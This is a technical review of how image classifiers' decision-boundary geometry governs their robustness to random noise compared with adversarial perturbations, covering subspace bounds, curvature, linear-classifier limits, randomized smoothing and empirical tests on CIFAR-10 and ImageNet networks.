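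The paper also tested noise that depended on the image, added only to nearly white pixels. The test used 30,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels, and set the threshold at 15%. For VGG-19, a deep network from 2014, the predicted noise radius was between ½√d and 2√d times the worst-case distance. The results roughly agreed, but the radius exceeded the upper limit for some images with many white pixels. The paper suggests that this happened because white pixels are often in the background, so the noise is not independent of the directions that matter to the network. A network that gives little weight to backgrounds would tolerate more of this noise.

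### Worst-case perturbations in a random subspace

Fawzi and colleagues (2016) study cases between random noise and worst-case perturbations. They pick a random k-dimensional subspace and look for the shortest perturbation within it that changes the label. This is the ordinary worst case when k = d, while at k = 1 they can search only in either direction along one random line.

When a perturbation is confined to a subspace, only the part of w in that subspace affects a linear classifier's output. A random subspace typically contains a fraction √(k/d) of the length of w, so the distance to the boundary within the subspace is about m√(d/k). By a lemma in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), the probability that this fraction falls short of √(k/d) by more than t is at most 2exp(−t²d/2).

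If a perturbation can use 1% of the dimensions, the boundary is therefore within about 10m, however large the image. When k is at least 250 and there are two labels, the 2016 bounds place the distance within about 15% of the formula's value, with probability at least 70%. The distance along a single random line varies much more, because the line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a subspace built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", printed at random sizes and positions. Its dimension was about 1/228 of the image's. Adding a combination of these words, too faint to see, changed an image's label to "pineapple". They acknowledge that this subspace wasn't strictly random.

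### Curved boundaries

The same results hold for a curved boundary if it is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure its curvature, κ, by fitting balls against it from either side. At each point of the boundary, they find the largest ball that touches it there without crossing it, taking the smaller of the two sides. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has κ = 0. Their condition is

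κm ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (k/d),

where ζ is at least 1 and approaches 1 as k grows. The distance in the subspace is then between 0.875 and 1.45 times m√(d/k), apart from the constants that already appear in the linear case. The condition applies separately to each pair of labels, and only to boundaries near the input. The corners where two boundaries meet don't count, although the curvature there may be infinite.

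The ratio k/d appears because a search in a random subspace moves mostly parallel to the boundary's tangent plane, covering a distance of about m√(d/k). Over that distance, a boundary with curvature κ can depart from its tangent plane by about κm²d/(2k). The flat approximation works only if this departure is small compared with m. At k = d/100, the condition requires every ball to have a radius of at least 500m. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the radius must exceed 15,000m, even with ζ = 1.

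Franceschi and colleagues use a different condition, which they call "locally approximately flat". Within a distance η of the input, the boundary has to stay between two parallel planes, at distances (1 − γ)m and (1 + γ)m from the input, for some small γ. The lower bound on the noise radius is then multiplied by 1 − γ and the upper bound by 1 + γ, and the gradient of f at the nearest boundary point replaces w. The region has to extend at least as far as the noise does, so in the running example the boundary has to stay nearly flat out to more than 20 times its distance from the input.

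This condition doesn't require a smooth boundary, which matters for networks built from rectified linear units, which return positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so its curvature is "everywhere either zero or undefined" (*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, 2018). Any measured curvature therefore describes how the boundary bends across pieces on a larger scale.

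### Early tests on deep networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the subspace formula on four image classifiers, all small by later standards. They took 1,000 random images per classifier, drew a new subspace for each image, and divided the measured distance by m√(d/k). This ratio would be 1 if the formula matched exactly. The table shows its mean and standard deviation for each classifier.

| Network and images | k/d = 1/4 | k/d = 1/36 | k/d = 1/100 |
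|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The match is close, but even the smallest ImageNet subspaces have about 1,500 dimensions, so the table does not test a single random direction. The distances also come from a search that can miss shorter perturbations, both in the subspace and in the full space, so the ratio could be too high or too low.

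Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant, 0.72, to a linear MNIST classifier at ε = 1.5%, then used it to predict VGG-19's random-noise radius on 200 ImageNet photographs. The predictions were accurate for every exponent s they tried.

They also predicted how coarsely one can round an image's brightness values before the network changes its label. Their formula gives a tolerated rounding step of about 0.81√d times the smallest per-pixel change that an attacker needs, where d is the number of input values. For VGG-19, which has 150,528 input values, the factor is about 315. So if an attacker can change a photograph's label by moving each value by a tenth of a brightness level, the label should stay the same when the photograph is rounded from 256 levels to about 8. The prediction was a good approximation on 8,000 photographs, most of which kept their label at 8 levels.

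### Later evidence on flatness

Ford and colleagues compared the noise level at which a classifier makes 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. For a flat boundary, the distance should be 2.33 times the noise level. Most of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results, plotted as medians over groups of 50 images, were close to this ratio. In one ImageNet example, assuming a flat boundary gave a predicted distance of 0.246 to the nearest image classified as "miniature poodle", and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack free to aim at any label found an error at 0.024 for the same photograph, so an estimate based on one rival label can miss a much closer boundary with another.

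Direct measurements show less uniform curvature. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports the decision boundary's principal curvatures, which measure how strongly a surface bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Averaged over 1,000 inputs, the large majority were close to zero, but the boundary was highly curved along a few directions, which were shared between inputs.

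Curvature along only a few directions has little effect on how much random noise a classifier tolerates. In the running example at ε = 1%, the noise moves the input by about 0.43 along any one direction. If the boundary bends along that direction with a radius of 1, equal to its distance from the input, it departs from the tangent plane by only about 0.43²/2, or 0.09. Curvature along many directions would matter if the boundary bent the same way along all of them, but bends in opposite ways partly cancel. The theorems' worst-case limit on curvature is therefore stricter than random noise requires.

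*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that the boundaries are flat. It examines straight lines between pairs of points on the boundary. If the boundary were flat, the network would score the two labels equally all along such a line. The scores instead varied widely, and the paper concludes that the boundaries are "far from linear". This rules out a boundary that is flat everywhere, but it is weaker evidence against the local condition, because the lines join chosen points and don't run in random directions around one input.

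Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, compared chosen and random directions using a method that they say corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to all previous ones, until they had 50 directions. If a ten-label classifier's boundaries were all flat, at most nine of these directions could reach a boundary, because any further direction would run parallel to every boundary. The networks' boundaries were close to the image in all 50 directions. Curvature, measured on 50 images, was also notably larger in these chosen subspaces than in random ones. The flat approximation is therefore much better suited to random noise than to a search for several different attacks.

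A similar contrast should appear in experiments on random subspaces. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes a design that fixes the maximum perturbation size and records how often an attack succeeds as the subspace grows. Under the √(d/k) rule, doubling the permitted size should cut the number of dimensions needed to a quarter. The paper stresses that its statistics are for random subspaces, and that particular subspaces probably allow more successful attacks.

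Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter, yet Ford and colleagues found that their adversarially trained network departed furthest from the prediction for a flat boundary, with the nearest error further away than the noise results implied. This may be because adversarial training usually increases the variety of labels near an image, as Paiton and colleagues also found. If nine flat boundaries lie at the same distance in different directions, noise has about nine times as many chances to cross one, so a total failure rate of 1% corresponds to a distance of about 3.06σ instead of 2.33σ. The attack used to find the nearest error may also have missed closer ones.

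## Why a linear two-class classifier can come out infinitely robust

In the running example, a perturbation of length 1 changes the label. Yet the same classifier is infinitely robust by some reasonable measures of the effect of random noise. No amount of noise makes it wrong at least half the time, the distance to its boundary, averaged over random directions, is infinite, and no amount of noise shifts its average score.

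These results all define robustness as the amount of noise, or the distance, at which some effect appears. For every random draw that moves the input towards a flat boundary, an equally likely draw moves it just as far away. The two draws offset each other, so the effect never appears and the robustness comes out infinite. This reasoning is valid, but it does not show that the classifier's label can't change. A chosen perturbation of length 1 always changes it, and a random draw sometimes does.

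### A failure threshold of one half

The failure probability, Φ(−m/σ), stays below one half however large σ is. In the running example it is 0.460 at σ = 10 and 0.496 at σ = 100.

The noise radius is therefore infinite under both published definitions if the threshold ε is one half or more. No noise scale meets Franceschi and colleagues' condition, and every sphere meets Fawzi and colleagues' 2015 condition.

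The ceiling holds for any noise, Gaussian or not, in which η and −η are equally likely, because w·η and w·(−η) have opposite signs, so at most one can push the score past zero. Franceschi and colleagues use this step in their proofs, where they write the failure probability as half the probability that |w·η| is at least |f(x)|. One-sided noise has no such ceiling. If a faulty lamp can only brighten a picture, and brightening moves the picture towards the boundary, the failure probability can reach 1.

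Just below one half the radius is finite but enormous:

| Threshold ε | Noise radius, in units of m√d | Noise radius in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 23.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 3.9 | 219 |
| 0.49 | 40 | 2,210 |
| 0.499 | 399 | 22,100 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | Infinite |

When ε is near ½, the radius is about 0.40/(½ − ε) times m√d, so it grows tenfold each time the gap between ε and ½ shrinks tenfold.

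The published theorems on the noise radius exclude this region, since they require ε below 1/12 or 1/3. The radius comes out infinite when someone defines failure as being wrong at least as often as right. This is a very lenient test for a classifier with two labels, though it sounds natural. At ε = 0.49 in the running example, σ is about 40, while the colour values run only from 0 to 1. Noise this large leaves nothing of the picture visible, but the classifier still gets the right label 51% of the time. Methods that estimate a network's robustness by treating it as locally linear have the same 50% ceiling on the error rate for each pair of labels.

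The ceiling also assumes that noisy values may leave the valid range. If the software clips every colour value to between 0 and 1 after adding the noise, very strong noise turns each value into 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the original picture was. The average score then becomes the score of a uniform mid-grey image. If that grey image lies at distance 1 on the wrong side of the boundary, and the weights are evenly spread, the noisy score is roughly Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation ½. The failure probability then tends to 97.7%, compared with 2.3% if the grey image lies at distance 1 on the right side.

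### The average distance to the boundary

Another natural measure is the directional distance, averaged over random directions. Let v be a random direction of length 1, and let v₁ be its component towards the boundary. Each unit travelled along v brings the input closer to the boundary by v₁, so an input at distance m reaches the boundary after m/v₁ units. If v₁ is zero or negative, the input never reaches it. Half of all directions point away from the boundary, so the plain average over all directions is infinite.

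Leaving those directions out still gives an infinite average, because enough of the remaining directions run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only very far away.

The three-dimensional case shows why. There, v₁ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so among the directions that reach the boundary, the share that need more than t units is exactly m/t. One in ten need more than 10m, and one in a hundred need more than 100m. Distances between 10m and 100m contribute 2.3m to the average. Distances between 100m and 1,000m are ten times rarer but ten times longer, so they also contribute 2.3m. Each further tenfold band adds the same amount, and there are infinitely many bands, so the average is infinite.

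In d dimensions the density of v₁ is proportional to (1 − v₁²)^((d−3)/2). Its height at zero is about √(d/2π), or 22 when d = 3,072. The integral of 1/v₁ from a to b is ln(b/a), so small positive values of v₁ between a and b contribute about 22m ln(b/a) to the average of m/v₁. This contribution grows without limit as a approaches zero. A density above zero at v₁ = 0 is enough to make the average infinite, so the same result holds in every dimension from two upwards.

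The average distance measured in an experiment is always finite, but it tends to grow with the number of directions sampled. In the running example, about 4.4% of the directions that reach the boundary need more than 1,000 units to do so and 0.44% need more than 10,000, so a larger sample usually includes longer distances. The sample average is typically about 275 for 100 such directions, 480 for 10,000 and 680 for a million. Two laboratories could therefore publish very different figures for the same classifier because one sampled more directions than the other.

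In their 2016 paper, Fawzi and colleagues search both ways along a random line, so they miss the boundary only if the line is parallel to it, which has probability zero. The distance is then m/|v₁|. This has the same distribution as the distance along directions that reach the boundary, so its mean is infinite too. Their theorem avoids the infinite mean by giving a range that contains the distance with a stated probability. For a single line and two labels, the distance lies between 0.31 and 33 times m√d with probability at least 70%. Halving the theorem's allowed probability of error doubles the top of the range, as expected when the probability that the distance exceeds t falls only like 1/t.

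The mean distance to the boundary becomes finite if we search a random plane instead of a random line. The shortest distance within the plane is large only if two independent components of w are both close to zero, which is much rarer than one being close to zero. The mean is about 1.25m√d, or 69 in the running example.

For single directions, there are several finite alternatives to the mean:

| Summary | In units of m√d | In the running example |
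|---|---|---|
| Median over directions that reach the boundary | 1.48 | 82 |
| Harmonic mean over all directions | 2.5 | 139 |
| Inverse root-mean-square over lines searched both ways | 1 | 55.4 |

The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the distances and then takes the reciprocal of the result. A direction that never reaches the boundary contributes zero to the average. The average reciprocal is 1/(m√(2πd)), so the harmonic mean is √(2π)·m√d. The inverse root-mean-square averages the squared reciprocals, then takes the reciprocal of the square root. It equals exactly m√d in any dimension, because the squared components of a unit vector sum to 1 and so average 1/d.

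For a linear classifier, the noise radius at threshold ε is the distance within which a share ε of all directions reach the boundary. Only half of all directions ever reach it, so the median distance over those directions is the noise radius at ε = 25%. The median over all directions is the noise radius at ε = 50%, which is infinite.

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) also uses a median when analysing a linear classifier's distances to the boundary within chosen subspaces. An ideal classifier would give no weight to directions that carry no information about the label, so its distance to the boundary along them would be infinite. The paper proves that the distances stay finite after training on a limited number of examples, because such training leaves some weight on those directions by chance.

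Many of these distances have no meaning for real images. Valid images form a cube with sides of length 1 and a diagonal of √3,072, or 55.4, so the median of 82 is longer than the distance between any two of them. A line drawn from the mid-grey image in a random direction typically leaves the cube after about 7.5 units. The chance that it first crosses a decision boundary whose nearest point is 1 unit away is less than one in a billion.

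### The average score

Noise with mean zero doesn't change a linear classifier's average score, which stays at f(x) at every noise level. At σ = 100, the running example's classifier gives the wrong label 49.6% of the time, but its average score is still exactly 1 because the large positive and negative shifts cancel.

Averaging the scores over the noisy inputs and then reading off a label always gives the original label, but labelling each noisy input first and then taking the fraction that are right gives p.

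Kersting, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Harmonic Machine Learning Models are Robust*, propose a measure based on local averages. For a model with output f, they define

γ(x, r) = | f(x) − the average of f over the ball of radius r around x |.

A function is harmonic if γ is zero everywhere. One example is the steady-state temperature across a metal plate. Kersting and colleagues use γ as a proxy for robustness, where lower is better. Computing γ requires only the model's outputs, so a company can monitor a deployed model without knowing the correct labels.

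Kersting and colleagues call a linear function "trivially harmonic". Its γ is zero at every point and radius, even if the boundary moves from 1 unit away to a thousandth of a unit away. For a smooth score and a small radius, γ is approximately r²/(2(d + 2)) times the absolute value of the sum of the score's second derivatives, so it measures a kind of curvature. A linear classifier's distance to the boundary depends on the score gap and the slope, neither of which affects γ. A curved score can also have γ = 0 if its curvatures cancel, as in one of the paper's test functions, x₀² − x₁² + x₂² − … − xₙ². Kersting and colleagues don't recommend fully harmonic models, because a harmonic function has no local maxima or minima, which they consider too restrictive.

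Applying the same formula to labels instead of scores gives a different measure. If the two labels are 0 and 1, the average over the ball is the share of the ball with label 1, so γ is the share whose label differs from that of x, which is the failure probability for noise drawn uniformly from the ball. For a linear classifier, γ is zero until r exceeds m, then rises towards one half.

Kersting and colleagues use labels in their first test, which classifies three wines from two chemical measurements. A well-fitted decision-tree model was 83% accurate on test data with an average γ of 0.014, and an overfitted one was 80% accurate with an average of 0.051. The average depends on the length of the boundary, since γ is above zero only within r of it. For a straight boundary across a region of height H, they derive an average of 2r/(πH). Their formula uses points on a circle of radius r, whereas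 the filled disc in the definition would give 4r/(3πH).

Even when the classifier outputs labels, changes can cancel if there are more than two labels. Suppose the wine types are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and noise changes the label of a type 1 wine to 0 and to 2 equally often. The average label is still 1, so γ is zero however often the label changes.

For images, the paper uses the score of the predicted class. It tests two networks, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, on greyscale photographs of ten kinds of animal, altering 25 pixels one at a time and always choosing the change that gives the highest γ. Cat photographs classified by the Vision Transformer had the highest average γ in the test, 0.082, and 76% of them kept their label. Butterfly photographs classified by ResNet-50 had an average γ of 0.038, and only 52% kept theirs. The paper combines γ with the network's confidence to predict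 stability and reports a reasonable correlation, with exceptions. This pair is one of them, because the butterflies should be more stable than the cats by the combined figure (0.36 against 0.12) as well as by γ alone.

These values may partly reflect the score's slope rather than its curvature, because the test uses a small sample. To save time, it averages over about 20 single-pixel changes drawn at random from 20,000. A sample this small will rarely contain both a change and its opposite, so the shifts don't cancel fully, and even a linear score would show a γ above zero, in proportion to its slope.

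### Recovering the boundary distance from p

The label-keeping probability itself never makes the linear classifier look perfect. At every finite noise level above zero, the failure probability Φ(−m/σ) is positive. Solving p = Φ(m/σ) for m gives

m = σΦ⁻¹(p).

A single value of p, at any noise level, therefore determines the length of the shortest label-changing perturbation.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's answer with the label it would give most often to noisy copies of the input. For a linear classifier with two labels, they show that this label matches the original at every noise level, which is the one-half ceiling in another form. They also show that σΦ⁻¹(p) equals m exactly, and that for every length greater than m, some perturbation of that length changes the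 label.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem covers any classifier. With two labels, it guarantees that the vote stays the same for every perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). To prove it, they look for the classifier whose vote changes under the shortest perturbation, among all those with the same p at x. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. So for a given p, no classifier's vote is easier to overturn than the linear classifier's.

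In practice p comes from a finite number of noisy copies, and the accuracy of the recovered distance depends on the noise level. For the running example with 10,000 copies:

| Noise level σ | Label-keeping probability p | σΦ⁻¹(p) | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.691 | 1 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.540 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.504 | 1 | 1.25 |

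At σ = 100 the error is larger than the distance, so 10,000 copies are too few to extract the information, although p still contains it in principle.

Very weak noise causes the opposite problem. At σ = 0.25, a sample of 10,000 copies contains 0.3 failures on average, and 73% of such samples contain none. The simplest estimator of p, which Han and colleagues call naïve, is the share of copies that keep their label. With no failures it equals 1, and σΦ⁻¹(1) is infinite. The result is infinite only because the sample is too small.

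Using a cautious lower estimate of p prevents the estimated robustness from being infinite, but also limits how large it can be. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), the guaranteed radius for a linear classifier at σ = 1 stops growing once the input is about 4 units from the boundary, although in theory it should equal the distance. For example, if all of 100,000 copies keep their label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that m is at least 3.8σ, whether the input is 5 or 10 units away.

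### Regions of other shapes

The one-half ceiling is specific to a flat boundary between two labels. As the noise grows, its starting point matters less and less, and p approaches the share of directions in which the region with x's label extends for ever. The limit varies greatly with the shape of the region, even for the same boundary distance m:

| Region that has the label of x | Limit of the failure probability | Noise radius at ε = ½ |
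|---|---|---|
| Half of space (linear, two labels) | 1/2 | Infinite |
| A 120° wedge (linear, three symmetric labels) | 2/3 | 2.5m√d |
| A ball of radius m centred on x | 1 | About m |
| Everything except one ball-shaped pocket | 0 | Infinite |
| All of space (constant classifier) | 0 | Infinite |

Only the constant classifier in the last row has an infinite m as well.

With three labels, a linear classifier's failure probability can exceed one half. Suppose three weight vectors of equal length point 120° apart in a plane, with no bias terms, so that each label's region is a wedge, and x lies on the centre line of its wedge. The probability that noise makes any given rival label outscore the correct one is below one half. But very strong noise lands in each wedge about a third of the time, so the total failure probability tends to two thirds. It passes one half at σ = 2.5m, where m is the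 distance from x to the nearest boundary. With ten labels arranged as symmetrically as possible, the failure probability tends to 90% as σ grows.

Franceschi and colleagues extend their theorem on uniform noise to L labels by dividing ε equally among the L − 1 other labels, which lowers the guaranteed noise radius. In their experiments, the lower bound held even without this correction.

In high dimensions, narrowing a half-space slightly removes most of its directions. A cone whose sides make an angle of 90° with its axis is a half-space and contains half of all directions. In 3,072 dimensions, a cone with an angle of 89° contains only 17% of all directions, and one with an angle of 85° contains less than one in a million. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result about majority votes. With two labels, an unbounded region that fits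 inside a cone narrower than a half-space shrinks along the cone's axis when the vote uses strong enough noise. Cohen and colleagues showed that a half-space keeps its exact shape.

Suppose the region with the same label as x is bounded, for example a ball of radius 1 around x. Noise then changes the label whenever it is longer than 1. In high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have almost the same length, so the failure probability rises from about 2% to 98% as the typical noise length goes from 0.97 to 1.03. Random noise is almost as harmful as a chosen perturbation, and the √d advantage disappears. At ε = 1%, the linear classifier with the same m tolerates noise about 24 times as long.

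Mohapatra and colleagues calculate the σ at which such a ball loses the majority vote everywhere. With two labels, it is 0.651 in 3 dimensions and 0.141 in 50. The same calculation gives 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions. They also show that a region lying entirely within the range of valid images can't keep a majority anywhere once σ reaches 0.708, however many pixels the images have.

Real networks can behave like this for most labels. Mohapatra and colleagues took CIFAR-10 networks that had not trained on noisy images and measured the accuracy of the majority vote for each of the ten classes. Without noise, accuracy ranged from 78% to 96%. At σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy, while one class had 98%. The networks appear to default to one label under heavy noise. An image from that class could keep its label at any noise level, so the network would look infinitely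 robust on that class and very fragile on the rest. Training on noisy images reduces the imbalance, but at σ = 0.5 the worst class averaged 42% and the best 82%.

**Small pockets of error.** In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues left out the noise radius of radial basis function classifiers, a curved type that builds its scores from bumps centred on training examples. These classifiers often confine one label to "small pockets". In 3,072 dimensions, random noise can miss even a pocket that isn't small. Suppose the only inputs with the wrong label form a ball of radius 1 whose centre is 2 units from x. The boundary distance is 1, as in the running example, but fewer than one in 10⁹⁰⁰ directions meet the ball. The noise radius is infinite at any threshold that an experiment could use, and this time changing ε doesn't help.

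When a classifier has pockets, p also no longer determines m. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the input is at the centre of a pocket. In one version, the classifier returns −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and 1 everywhere else. With σ = 1, the majority vote returns 1 at every input, so its true robustness radius is infinite. At the centre, 54% of noisy copies get label 1, and the formula σΦ⁻¹(0.54) gives a radius of 0.1. The distance from the centre to the original classifier's boundary is 0.613. The formula is exact for a flat boundary, but in general it gives only a lower bound on the robustness of the vote.

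A constant classifier, which returns the same label for every input, has p = 1 at every noise level. Fawzi and colleagues give it as an example of a robust classifier with poor accuracy, and for the same reason they exclude linear classifiers whose boundary lies beyond all the data. At a threshold of one half, the noise radius is infinite for both a constant classifier and a linear one whose boundary is a thousandth of a unit from the input. The label-keeping probability p differs between them because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, p equals 1 under Gaussian noise only if the classifier is constant almost everywhere.

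## What averages over noise directions leave out

An average over noise directions weights each direction by its probability. If only a tiny share of directions leads to a wrong label, they hardly affect the average, even when a very small perturbation along one of them would change the label. In high dimensions this share is tiny even for a flat boundary, because almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary.

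### Nearly perpendicular directions

For a random unit vector v, the component v₁ towards the boundary is the cosine of the angle between v and the shortest route to the boundary. In three dimensions, v₁ exceeds 0.1 for 45% of directions. In 3,072 dimensions, it exceeds 0.1 for only about one direction in 70 million, even though a cosine of 0.1 is an angle of 84°, almost perpendicular to the shortest route.

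A perturbation of length r along v crosses a flat boundary at distance m only if v₁ is greater than m/r. So noise ten times as long as the shortest label-changing perturbation will almost never change the label of a 3,072-dimensional input. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound for noise spread uniformly over a ball of radius r around the input:

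failure probability ≤ ½(1 − m²/r²)^(d/2).

A short geometric argument gives the same bound. For r = 1, every point of the ball beyond the boundary lies within √(1 − m²) of the boundary point nearest to the input. These points therefore fit inside half a ball of radius √(1 − m²), and this half-ball has ½(1 − m²)^(d/2) times the volume of the unit ball.

For d = 3,072, the bound and the exact values are:

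| Radius of the noise ball | Exact failure probability | Upper bound | Average number of samples per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2m | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹³ | 6 × 10¹⁹³ |
| 5m | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 10m | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 73 million |
| 20m | 0.28% | 1.1% | 360 |
| 55.4m | 16% | 30% | 6 |

Sutton and colleagues conclude that the number of random samples needed to find even one failure grows exponentially with the dimension d. That holds if the length of the noise stays fixed as d grows. If the noise level σ stays fixed instead, the length grows like √d, and the bound on the failure probability approaches ½exp(−m²/2σ²), which doesn't depend on d. In the running example at σ = 0.5, about one noisy copy in 44 gets the wrong label.

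The paper notes that noise of fixed size per pixel behaves differently, but still applies its exponential estimate to defences based on random noise, including Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing uses Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, so the estimate doesn't apply to it when the boundary is flat.

### Accurate classifiers that look stable

The theorem concerns one input near one boundary. Sutton and colleagues use a model with two labels to show that a whole dataset can behave this way. The inputs of each label lie in a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the two balls lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at a distance c from it. The balls overlap when c is below 1, but in high dimensions nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Almost every input therefore lies on the correct side, at a distance of about c from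 the boundary.

The paper's theorems cover any distribution in the balls whose density doesn't exceed a fixed multiple of the uniform density. For uniform inputs the Gaussian approximation gives more exact figures. With c = 0.05 and noise of length 2.5, which is 50 times c and one of the cases that Sutton and colleagues simulated, the error rates are:

| Dimension | Error without noise | Error with noise |
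|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.28% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2% |
| 196,608 | Below 10⁻¹⁰⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

The last row corresponds to colour photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. At this size the classifier makes almost no errors with or without noise, although a perturbation of length 0.06 changes the label of almost every input. The same noise causes many errors at the size of CIFAR-10 images, so the classifier withstands the noise only when the dimension is large compared with the square of the ratio of noise length to boundary distance.

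An attacker can find the short perturbation easily, because in this model the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, points straight at the boundary. The perturbation also works on other inputs. If it pushes one input 0.1 past the boundary in 3,072 dimensions, it changes the label of another random input of the same class with at least 95% probability.

The contrast between noise and attacks disappears when there is no gap between the two labels. Sutton and colleagues replace the balls with two half-balls that meet at their flat faces. The typical distance to the boundary then shrinks like 1/√d, as fast as the noise's component towards the boundary. For noise of length r, the failure probability tends to arctan(r)/π, which is 25% at r = 1, whatever the dimension. (The lower bound printed in the paper has an extra factor of 2, which would take it above one half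 for strong noise.) Random tests therefore miss the vulnerability because of the gap, which an attacker can easily cross but which, if it stays fixed while the dimension grows, is too wide for noise of fixed length.

### Tests on networks

Sutton and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in trained networks. For three datasets they trained a small network on each pair of classes, and for ImageNet they used two existing networks. They attacked each image by moving along the gradient of the loss until the label changed. Then they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the successful attack's length, and recorded whether any changed the label.

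The table gives their results on test images. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. The noise columns cover only the images that the attack could change. The last column gives the prediction for a flat boundary at the distance the attack found.

| Dataset | Input dimension | Images the attack changed | Changed by noise 5 times as long | Changed by noise 10 times as long | Flat-boundary prediction for 10 times |
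|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% | 0.003% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% | 99% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | Not tested | 2.5% | Practically 0 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | Not tested | 1.4% | Practically 0 |

Noise five times as long as the attack rarely changed a label, even with 2,000 tries per image. But noise ten times as long changed labels far more often than predicted on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST.

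A likely reason is that the attack overstates the distance to the boundary, since it searches along only one direction. For CIFAR-10, half of the images would fail at least once in 2,000 tries if the true distance were about 0.6 times the attack's length. Two examples in Sutton and colleagues' 2024 journal version support this. Noise ten times the attack's length changed the label of a cat photograph in 4.15% of tries and of an aeroplane photograph in 0.2%. A flat boundary would give these rates if its distance were about a third of the attack's length for the cat and half for the aeroplane.

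Fashion-MNIST departs from the prediction in the other direction. The perturbation found by a successful attack can't be shorter than the distance to the boundary, so the low failure rate at ten times that perturbation's length suggests that the boundary curves away from many of the images.

Sutton and colleagues found that adding noise during training had little effect on the share of CIFAR-10 images whose classification the attack could change, and that strong noise reduced accuracy. Ford and colleagues, by contrast, found that training with Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to attacks. The results may disagree because the measures differ. Sutton and colleagues count an image as susceptible if an attack of length up to 5 succeeds, but successful attacks in the aeroplane and cat task had an average length of only about 1.2. A network could therefore double its distance to the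 boundary and still have nearly as many susceptible images.

### What noise errors say about the nearest error

Ford and colleagues asked how close the nearest error should be, given that a network makes some errors in noise. For a flat boundary, the distance is exactly m = σΦ⁻¹(p), and their networks mostly followed this formula.

In a CIFAR-10 example from Ford and colleagues, the random failures contained information about the direction of a nearby error. At σ = 0.05 the error rate was about 1.7%, which would put a flat boundary at a distance of 0.106 from the clean image. An attack found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues then averaged many of the noisy images that the network had misclassified. The network also misclassified the average, which was only 0.33 from the clean image, whereas a typical noise vector at this σ has length 2.8. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise that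 run parallel to the boundary and keeps the part that points towards it.

Without a flat boundary, the error rate says much less about the clean image. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary would be 0.23 away, as before. In general the nearest error can be at any distance up to about 5.7:

- **Upper limit.** If there is no error within a distance R of the clean image, only noise longer than R can cause one. Since 1% of noise vectors are longer than 5.7, R can be at most 5.7. It reaches this value when the safe region is a ball around the image.
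- **Lower limit.** There is none. A pocket of errors can lie as close to the image as we like and be too small to affect the error rate.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric bound

Ford and colleagues also give a result that needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. It concerns the distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error, instead of the distance from the clean image. If the failure probability μ is below one half, then

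median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ).

The right-hand side is the boundary distance that a linear classifier with the same failure probability would have. The result follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which states that among all regions with the same probability under Gaussian noise, a half-space gains the least probability when the region expands by a distance t in every direction. A noisy copy therefore lies within t of an error with probability at least Φ(t/σ − Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)).

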